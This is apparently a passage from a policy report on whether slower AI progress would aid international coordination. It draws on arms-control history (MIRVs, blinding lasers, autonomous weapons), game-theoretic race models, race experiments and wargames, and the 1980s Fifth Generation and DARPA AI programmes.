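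In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two governments agreed to a limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side, which was high enough for both to keep building.

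### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, but only after a long delay. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). American companies began developing laser weapons two or three years later, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996). Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the issue as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most delegations thought such weapons were science fiction.

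The Red Cross held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how the lasers worked, what they did to the eye and whether existing law already forbade them. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. The conference was meant to deal with landmines, which had caused a public outcry, and only persistent pressure from Sweden kept other subjects open for discussion. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed one.

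Within nine months it had reversed its position. In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck recalls that these products seemed bad for the campaign but ended many governments' indifference.

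Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that the United States would support a ban. One of his officials told Arkin there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. The conference adopted the ban on 13 October. The Army cancelled its laser just over a month after signing the first production contract.

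The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons was easy to accept because it was narrow. Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, notes that Sweden and its allies won over major military powers by restricting the ban to weapons aimed at people. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. The treaty, reproduced in lagen.nu's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), prohibits states from using lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, or transferring them to anyone, but does not forbid making them. Ten countries wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would need verification, and the chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive.

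Expert meetings during the 22 years between the first proposal and the treaty meant that campaigners had medical evidence, answers to the usual objections and a draft text ready when the subject finally got attention. The chairman of the final negotiations could set aside only four half-day sessions for it, and they were enough. But the timing of the ban depended on when the lasers reached the market. If they had arrived ten years later, the treaty would probably have come about ten years later too.

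### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets with little or no human control. Campaigners called for a ban in 2012, and in November 2013 the members of the convention that had produced the laser ban decided to discuss the subject. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

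The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. That rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, because the Pentagon had decided it could do without the weapon. No major military power has decided the same about autonomous weapons.

The dates give only limited support to the Brazilian ambassador's explanation, quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets by themselves in a few conflict zones, but no army has introduced them on a large scale, so diplomats had 13 years in which the weapon was still rare. During that time a large majority of countries came to support the idea of a treaty, which might not have happened if the technology had moved faster, but the states that build the weapons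 did not change their position.

### What moved the parties

| Weapon | First proposal for limits | Talks | Agreement | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVs | January 1967 | November 1969, after 3 years | No limit in 1972; equal ceilings outlined in November 1974, after 8 years | United States 1970, after 3 years; Soviet Union 1974, after 7 |
| Blinding lasers | 1973 | Expert meetings from 1989, after 16 years; negotiations from January 1995, after 22 | October 1995, after 22 years | Never widespread |
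| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | First UN meeting in 2014, after 2 years | 2028 at the earliest, after 16 years | Limited use by 2026, after 14 years |

None of the decisive governments changed position just because time had passed. In January 1995, American policy on lasers had been the same for two decades. It changed within a few months once a product was on sale and people were campaigning against it.

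Demonstrations that a weapon worked helped some bans and hindered others. The laser on sale at an arms fair helped the ban because anyone could soon have a cheap, portable weapon that the Pentagon saw little use for. Successful MIRV tests made a ban harder because they showed the American military that it could rely on the technology. Armed drones seem to be having the same effect as the MIRV tests. The effect depends on whether the most powerful states conclude from a demonstration that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

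Parity helped rivals reach agreement, but it sometimes came too late to prevent a weapon's deployment. The Soviet Union would not negotiate while it was behind, and the United States would not give up a technology in which it led, so they agreed on equal limits for MIRVs only when both had them. They agreed sooner to limit missile defences, which neither had built on a large scale. In April 1970 the Soviet delegation promptly accepted an American offer to limit defences to the two capitals, and a treaty followed in 1972.

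If AI progress is slow and China roughly catches up with the US by 2045, as Forethought expects, the two countries could reach parity without any diplomacy. Judging by the history of MIRVs, parity would make a deal easier, provided it came before either country had the dangerous system.

A popular view is that crises, rather than extra time, lead to arms control agreements. Its best example is the test ban treaty of 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear tests since 1958 without success. Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they signed a ban on all tests except those underground. If AI follows this pattern, slower progress could delay an agreement as much as it delays the danger, because there would be fewer frightening events to push governments to act.

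The three weapons cases support only part of this view. The crisis in Czechoslovakia stopped a negotiation just when both governments were ready for it. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who worked on the talks, later argued that Johnson would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs in the autumn of 1968 if not for the invasion. The ban on blinding lasers came without a crisis over lasers, because no one had yet used them to blind an army, although public anger about landmines led to the conference that adopted the ban.

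Governments can do more with a sudden opportunity when the preparation is already done. The campaigners against blinding lasers had a text and six years of expert work to draw on, whereas Nixon's officials were still arguing over their position a week before the April 1970 negotiations. Drafting AI rules and testing inspection equipment during slow years could therefore help later, even if no government was yet willing to sign an agreement.

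### How far AI resembles these weapons

The race over MIRVs is the closest parallel to the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and the United States was ahead but expected its lead to last longer than it did. In 1969, the American arms control agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its largest missiles by 1978, but the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974.

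Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but they cannot show how many warheads a silo holds or what software a data centre is running. MIRVs, however, had to fly thousands of kilometres in tests that the rival could watch, whereas a company can train and test an AI indoors. A foreign government may learn only months later that the AI has passed the point of no return. This is why *AI 2040* relies on inspectors inside data centres, whom the Soviet Union would never have allowed into its silos in 1970.

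Smith warned in 1969 that if negotiators leave some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, so the race shifted to warheads. An AI agreement that limited only chips or only algorithms would likewise encourage developers to rely more on the other. Slower progress would not remove this problem, and would give both sides more time to exploit whatever the agreement left out.

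AI differs most from all three weapons in its commercial value. The House subcommittee heard estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion for the whole MIRV programme, but no civilian business depended on it. Lasers were already commercially valuable in 1995, and diplomats avoided a conflict with industry by banning only one purpose. They could ban some uses of AI in the same way, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, but not the automation of AI research, because the coding skill that companies sell to their customers also speeds up the development of the next model.

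The ban on blinding lasers also works without inspectors, but an AI deal could not. Other states can live with the risk that one of them secretly makes blinding lasers, because it would gain very little. A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain an overwhelming advantage.

Autonomous weapons have the same inspection problem as AI in a more extreme form. A drone that needs a human operator and one that doesn't may be identical machines with different software, and the software can change overnight. Much of the technology also has commercial uses, in cars and delivery drones. Autonomous weapons have the least encouraging record at the UN of the three, and they are the only case that involves AI directly.

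### How long agreements last

An agreement that comes early also has to survive until it is needed.

| Agreement | Began | Lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium | 1958 | 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| SALT I limits on missile launchers | 1972 | 5 years | The fixed term ran out |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 30 years | The United States withdrew |
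| Blinding laser protocol | 1998 | 28 years so far | Still in force |
| New START | 2011 | 15 years | It expired without a successor |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Under 3 years with the United States in it | The United States withdrew |

Three of the six treaties had ended or lost a main party within ten years. That share happens to be close to the AI Futures Project's 48 percent estimate for its own deal, though a different choice of six treaties could give a different figure. The laser protocol is a poor guide to an AI deal because it requires so little of its members. In the 1969 memorandum, Wheeler used the testing moratorium as an argument against informal pauses. By his count, the Soviet Union carried out 113 tests in the year after it broke the moratorium without warning.

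Under the Iran deal of July 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The American government estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying, but a new American president withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran gradually resumed enrichment with better centrifuges, and within four years the time it needed had fallen to weeks, less than before the deal. An AI agreement that let chips accumulate could similarly leave its members with less warning than before if it failed.

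New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated it in about a year, partly because an older treaty was about to expire, and it came into force in February 2011. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It was in force for 15 years, but inspections took place only in the first nine. An AI deal that took effect in 2030 and followed the same course would lose its inspectors in 2039 and expire in 2045. If superintelligence became possible only in 2045, each country would by then have had six years to cheat without being inspected.

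## A formal model of an AI race, with slower progress

Without an agreement, companies and states decide for themselves how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of that decision simple enough to solve with algebra. In the model, several teams of differing capability compete to build the first powerful AI, and any of them can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

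| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more capability matters compared with skimping |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
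| Δ | The gap in capability between the best team and the second best |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

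### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower is less capable by Δ, so it can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore overtakes only if

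s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Unless the leader is completely safe, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a small gap of 0.1, the highest safety the leader can choose and still win is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a large gap of 0.4, the leader can choose 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 percent. If it tried for 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a safety of 0.5, for a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for staying behind. The leader wins in every case, but it accepts a higher chance of disaster when its rival is close. OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027* resembles the case with the small gap.

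### Number of teams, enmity, information and capability

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With complete ignorance, all the teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

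s = µ/(en),

again up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety, and a higher µ means more.

The table gives the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the formulas for all three cases.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 19% | 44% |
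| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they bring the top two closer together in capability. The average gap with n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. The one exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5, the risk then falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

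Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed.

More enmity never makes the race safer. With two teams, µ = 1 and capabilities known to all, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42 to 67 percent.

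The result on information surprised Armstrong and colleagues: the race is safest when nobody knows anything. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners. But part of this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a team's score, the first of two teams wins with probability

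exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent if m is 20. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut corners. In this version, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive.

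### What slow progress would change in the model

The model does not include time, so slower progress can affect the result only by changing µ, the number of teams, the gap, the enmity or what the teams know.

On the slow path, more teams would probably catch up. In the table, going from two teams to five at µ = 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent when everyone's capability is known. A shortage of money could instead reduce the number of teams, since weak companies might fail or merge. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to do this. But having less money would not necessarily make the surviving firms more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner but may raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

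What teams would learn about each other depends on why progress is slow. If chips are the limit, rivals can estimate each other's capability from purchases and data centres, but if everyone is waiting for a new idea, nobody knows who will have it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A long stall could restore some of that ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter less when researchers are searching widely for something that works, and more when they are improving an existing technology. The race could therefore be fairly calm during a stall and become dangerous soon after someone publishes the missing idea.

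Slow progress could also raise µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. If AI is late because it is hard to build, a team gains little by skipping safety tests, because doing so doesn't provide a missing idea or a chip factory. With five informed teams, doubling µ lowers the risk from 67 to 45 percent, which almost cancels the effect of going from two teams to five. But µ might not rise if safety research needs the same scarce resource, because a company short of chips gains more by taking them from its safety team.

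Slower progress could raise or lower enmity between rivals, since they would have more years in which to build trust or fall out. The model therefore has no general result on whether a slower race is safer.

### A prize that is further away

A company usually values a distant prize less than a near one. At a discount rate of r per year, a prize t years away is worth exp(−rt) of its full value today. At 10 percent, a prize two years away is worth 82 percent of its full value, and one eight years away is worth 45 percent. A company that could raise its chance of winning a trillion-dollar prize by five percentage points should pay up to about $41 billion to do so if the prize is two years away, but only about $22 billion if it is eight years away.

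A company may spend less on the race without becoming more careful. If success, defeat and disaster would all come eight years from now, discounting shrinks all three equally. The follower in the two-team model then compares 0.45(s − Δ) with 0.45s(1 − e), and the common factor doesn't change its choice. The delay affects safety only if the company also has something to lose sooner, such as this year's revenue.

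*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes revenue earned during the race. Players need W rounds of development to win a prize B, and they share a smaller benefit b in every round. Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything. In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, and unsafe players come to dominate unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 percent. In a long race, b matters more, and safe players do better if the risk of a setback or of getting caught is high enough. With the paper's values of B = 10,000 and b = 4, B/W equals b at 2,500 rounds. A longer race has this effect only if AI earns money in the meantime. If progress is slow because customers aren't buying, companies have less revenue to protect.

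*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

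Let v be the top speed of development, g the speed of safety research, and λ the yearly risk once AI is ahead of safety, which for simplicity stays constant. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh set v to 1. For other speeds, their conditions become:

- the firms can sustain pacing if λ is at least (v − g)(α − β);
- all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium if λ is above (v − g)α.

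With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the two thresholds at full speed are 0.6 and 1.2, so the firms race. If development slows by half and safety research does not, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing is the only possible outcome. If safety research also slows by half, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. Both outcomes are possible in that case, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

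In this model, slower progress makes restraint easier even if safety research slows just as much, because each year of racing brings less profit at the same risk. Keeping the yearly risk the same is reasonable if the danger comes from having unsafe AI in use. If the danger comes from each new advance, slower progress also halves the yearly risk, to 0.25. The risk is then below both thresholds again, and the firms race as before.

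Impatience makes a distant prize less attractive, but if the risk grows as the race goes on, an impatient firm also cares less about the worst of it. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing for this reason. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. If progress were slower, the same delay would allow a smaller lead.

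A state that fears permanent defeat may not discount the future as a firm does. A firm prefers money now because it can invest it elsewhere, but a state can't invest in something else today and use the returns to regain its independence later. Suppose defeat would cause a state the same loss every year forever, starting eight years from now. At a 10 percent discount rate, the present value of those losses is 4.5 times the annual loss. At 1 percent it is 92 times the annual loss, only 6 percent less than if defeat were two years away. A state with that lower rate would race almost as hard for a prize eight years away as for one two years away.

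A state may also discount the danger of falling behind a rival and the danger from misaligned AI differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any unilateral pause makes the state less secure immediately, whereas the danger from misaligned AI still lies ahead. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are accelerating, even though under standard investment theory it is better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan explains this with a model in which each side tries to pre-empt the other.

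### Spending safety gains on speed

Slower progress would give safety researchers more years, but developers might use their findings to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or deploy the most powerful version they can build.

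In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the better-understood version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster per attempt. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, the states do not deploy it, and once they are level they use the safer one. If the risk is below about 17 percent, they always deploy the most powerful version they have. So if safety researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent, the states switch from attempts with a 5 percent risk to attempts with a 16 percent risk. Only improvements beyond that point reliably make the race safer, because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

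On the slow path, safety might improve in small steps over many years, and developers could respond to each step by deploying more boldly. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back results until they reduce the risk substantially, or work on making weaker versions of AI systems safer. Holding results back conflicts with the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies publish their safety research. Publication is easier to defend when rivals are very hostile, because they are then more likely to be deploying their most powerful systems already, and making those systems safer would be a real gain.

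*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a closer race is not always more dangerous. A hostile state that is behind, but not hopelessly so, may deploy early because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. The teams in Armstrong's model never learn anything new, so they have no reason to wait. Which model fits the slow path better depends on whether developers would still learn how to make their systems safe while they wait.

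### Tests in experiments and wargames

These models cannot forecast the chance of a disaster. Nobody has measured enmity or µ for real developers, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases. The teams in Armstrong's model all agree on how dangerous their AI is. Real developers disagree, and a developer that considers the danger negligible will race whatever the others do. The model also leaves out treaties, sabotage between teams and regulators.

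Experiments can at least test how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race game that 338 people played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won a prize. But a winner who had played unsafely could lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers predicted more caution at 90 percent than at 60 but found no difference. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

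The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. Among players who were level and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, which fits the reckless laggard described by Stafford and colleagues. The paper's title makes this sound more certain than it is. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and when both players had just played safely, the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

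In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and a version with up to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against Armstrong's result, because some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, and describing the same game differently could change their choices.

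Wargames are less controlled but include governments and negotiations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play states and AI companies. Companies usually raced, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Negotiations under time pressure usually failed, and the best outcomes required trust built over years. Extra time would therefore help players who started talking early. But governments that acted early on AI safety sometimes moved on to other goals, and their policies often gave too little weight to the distant future. Real officials may likewise be less patient than a state fearing permanent defeat should be. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable, so a slowdown that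 began with a chip shortage might also increase hostility.

The companies' racing in the game proves little, because the designers built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The findings about trust and failed negotiations are more informative, although they come from three facilitators' recollections.

Neither experiment varied the average length of the race. In the game of Fernández Domingos and Han, the prize of 100 is worth about 11 per round, while unsafe play earns 2 to 2.4. Lengthening the race to 90 rounds, or cutting the prize to 10, would reduce the prize to about 1 per round. Han and colleagues' model predicts that safe play would then spread, at least at the two higher levels of risk. If players in such an experiment remained just as reckless, there would be less reason to expect a distant prize to make a real race safer. The experiment would still involve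 strangers playing for small sums, whereas Japan and its rivals spent much larger sums in the 1980s on a race for AI in which progress disappointed.

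## The 1980s AI race with Japan, in which progress disappointed

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a "fifth generation" of computers that would understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain their conclusions. By the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had started programmes in response, and a group of American companies had founded a joint research institute. Japan missed its main target, and nobody else built the kind of computer MITI had described. The Americans gave up machine intelligence as a goal and funded faster computers instead.

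### What MITI promised

Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, traces the alarm abroad to Japan's earlier successes. In the late 1970s MITI had organised a joint project in which five companies learned to make densely packed chips, and by 1980 Japanese companies led the world in making them. Western governments feared that the same method would work for AI. But until then MITI had mostly helped companies catch up with technology that existed elsewhere.

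Work on the Fifth Generation project began in April 1982. MITI planned to develop basic techniques by 1984, then the components of a reasoning computer, and then, between 1989 and 1992, a prototype with 1,000 processors working in parallel. The prototype was meant to draw logical inferences at least a thousand times as fast as a typical workstation of the time.

MITI expected the eight participating companies to match its funding, but they only lent it researchers, whose costs the government paid. The government spent 54 billion yen, or about $300 million, over the ten years. According to a historian whom Ray cites, only the company that would build the hardware showed any enthusiasm. The companies were competing with IBM, and evidently most of them did not expect a thinking computer to help them soon.

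### The American and British answers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, more than the agency's computing office had spent in its first two decades. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won over Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument.

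Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, had other reasons for wanting it. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, and that American researchers had been short of money since the cuts of the mid-1970s. The Japanese threat therefore helped DARPA get money for work it already wanted to do. People who need money for AI today have the same reason to stress the threat from China, whether progress is fast or slow.

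DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders plan battles. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, reports that DARPA promised expert systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 per second, when existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. DARPA also promised computers that could do a billion calculations per second by 1992.

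Britain first considered working with Japan. The AI researcher Donald Michie reportedly compared this to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner", because the information would flow only one way. In 1983 the government instead launched the five-year Alvey programme, providing £200 million of its £350 million budget, with industry providing the rest. The programme funded about 200 joint computing projects, which were supposed to make British companies more competitive.

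The American companies founded their institute, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in 1982. They opened its laboratory in Texas in 1984, after a change in the antitrust laws that had discouraged competitors from doing research together. The European Commission responded with the ESPRIT research programme. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that government delegations returned from MITI's conference convinced that Japan organised industrial research better and could come to lead the world in computers. At the time, MITI had a plan but had not yet built anything.

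### When results fell short

MITI met its targets for the first phase but then fell behind. By the mid-1980s, according to a Nature article that Ray quotes, other approaches to parallel computing looked more promising. But MITI had told the finance ministry that it would build a machine with 1,000 processors, so it felt bound to continue. At an exhibition in 1992, the largest machines on display had 256 processors, and NEC, one of the participating companies, let its equipment appear without its logo. MITI extended the project by a year to reach 1,000 processors, and by another year to rewrite the software for ordinary computers.

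Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply to critics that the project's main purpose was basic research to benefit the whole world, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is hard to reconcile with MITI's original hope that companies would pay half the cost. It also doesn't explain why the project missed its target of 1,000 processors, which was a technical goal. But the project did train researchers, and Treleaven, writing for its final evaluation, considered the plan itself one of the project's main achievements.

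DARPA got its fast computers early. By 1988 a machine from one of its contractors, Thinking Machines, could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations per second on large problems. The expert systems did not improve at the same pace. *ARPA and SCI* explains that as the systems became larger, the number of combinations they had to consider grew too quickly, and that turning human knowledge into rules remained too difficult. The fast computers were in principle a compute overhang, but old hardware matters at the end of a stall only if the stall is fairly short. More than two decades passed before researchers found ways to turn such computing power into broadly capable AI, and by then the machines of 1988 were obsolete.

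Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon, where adding more rowers would not help. He ended the self-driving vehicle project and cut funding for expert systems, but gave more money to speech recognition, which was improving. One system could recognise 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though it was still ten times too slow for conversation. Schwartz also moved money to parallel computers. DARPA later called this work high performance computing and replaced machine intelligence with a set of "grand challenges". Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed when Strategic Computing ended in June 1993.

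Some of the work proved useful later. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) calls DARPA's vehicle a major advance in outdoor autonomous driving, and *ARPA and SCI* traces today's driverless taxis back to it. Roland and Shiman also credit a planning program from the initiative with saving the military more money in the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA was wrong mainly about how soon AI would work and which parts would work first.

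In Britain, the official evaluators praised the links Alvey had built between companies and universities, and Stansell adds in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that the programme drew leading scientists back to the country. But the evaluators called its effect on competitiveness "the major disappointment". British companies lost market share during the programme, and foreign owners bought all or part of several major ones. In the United States, MCC's members had wanted long-term research, but they reorganised it in the late 1980s to produce some results sooner.

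By the early 1990s few people still described AI as a race with Japan. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead in AI and software had grown during the decade. MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, was more cautious. MITI planned to try several approaches before choosing between them, did not plan to build a prototype, and expected foreign organisations to take part. American fear of Japan had moved to memory chips, where Japanese companies really were winning. In 1987 the Pentagon and 14 American chip manufacturers founded a consortium called Sematech to catch up, with each side to contribute about $500 million over five years.

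Disappointing progress thus ended the race over AI without an agreement, but the rivalry moved to another technology. The United States and China compete over many things besides AI, so a long stall in AI progress might not make them much friendlier.

### Cuts that had nothing to do with slow progress

DARPA's AI researchers lost funding twice in the 1980s. The first loss followed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, signed by President Reagan in December 1985, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Schwartz made the later cuts because he judged that AI was not progressing. Roland and Shiman provide budget figures for comparing the two rounds of cuts.

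| DARPA budget | Before | After | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer architecture, during 1986 | Nearly $40 million | $24 million | About −40% | Deficit law |
| AI in Strategic Computing, during 1986 | $21.5 million | $19.8 million | −8% | Deficit law |
| All AI and robotics, 1987 to 1989 | $47 million | Under $31 million | At least −34% | Too little progress |
| Expert systems, 1988 to 1990 | $5.2 million | $3 million | −42% | Too little progress |

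The deficit law mainly hurt the computer designers, whose work was going well. Strategic Computing's funding for AI had recovered by 1987, when it rose to $22.9 million. In 1988, while Schwartz was cutting AI, the whole program received $132 million, its highest annual total. Slow progress therefore seems to have changed what DARPA spent its money on more than how much it spent.

The two causes are partly connected. Because of the 1986 cuts, the vehicle and battle-planning projects did not get the parallel computers they expected, and some people in the programme blamed its failure on lack of money. Lack of money explains some of the delays well, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of the expert systems, which did not work at scale even when computers were fast enough. Schwartz was also sceptical of AI before taking the job, and a more sympathetic manager might have cut less. After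 one of the AI managers protested, DARPA restored much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

Other changes had even less to do with AI. In 1985 Strategic Computing spent 28 percent less than planned, largely because DARPA had moved research on a new chip material to Reagan's missile defence programme. In Britain, the Alvey programme was always due to end in 1988, after five years (Keliher, 1987, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*). The government had planned Alvey as the first half of a ten-year effort, but followed it with a smaller national programme and more spending on European research. Alvey's evaluators blamed its weak commercial results partly on companies' lack of long-term capital and of strategies for using the research. Faster progress in AI would not have provided either.

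Before the cuts of the late 1980s, DARPA had already reduced its support for AI in the mid-1970s, when its director, George Heilmeier, demanded practical results. Ray writes that exaggerated claims by enthusiasts had damaged the field's credibility in the West. In 1984, after funding had recovered, two researchers who had lived through the earlier cuts warned at a conference of another "AI winter". The recovery had taken less than ten years, partly because politicians were afraid of Japan. Disappointment with AI can evidently give way to alarm quite quickly when a rival appears to be moving ahead.

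### A disappointment paid for with private money

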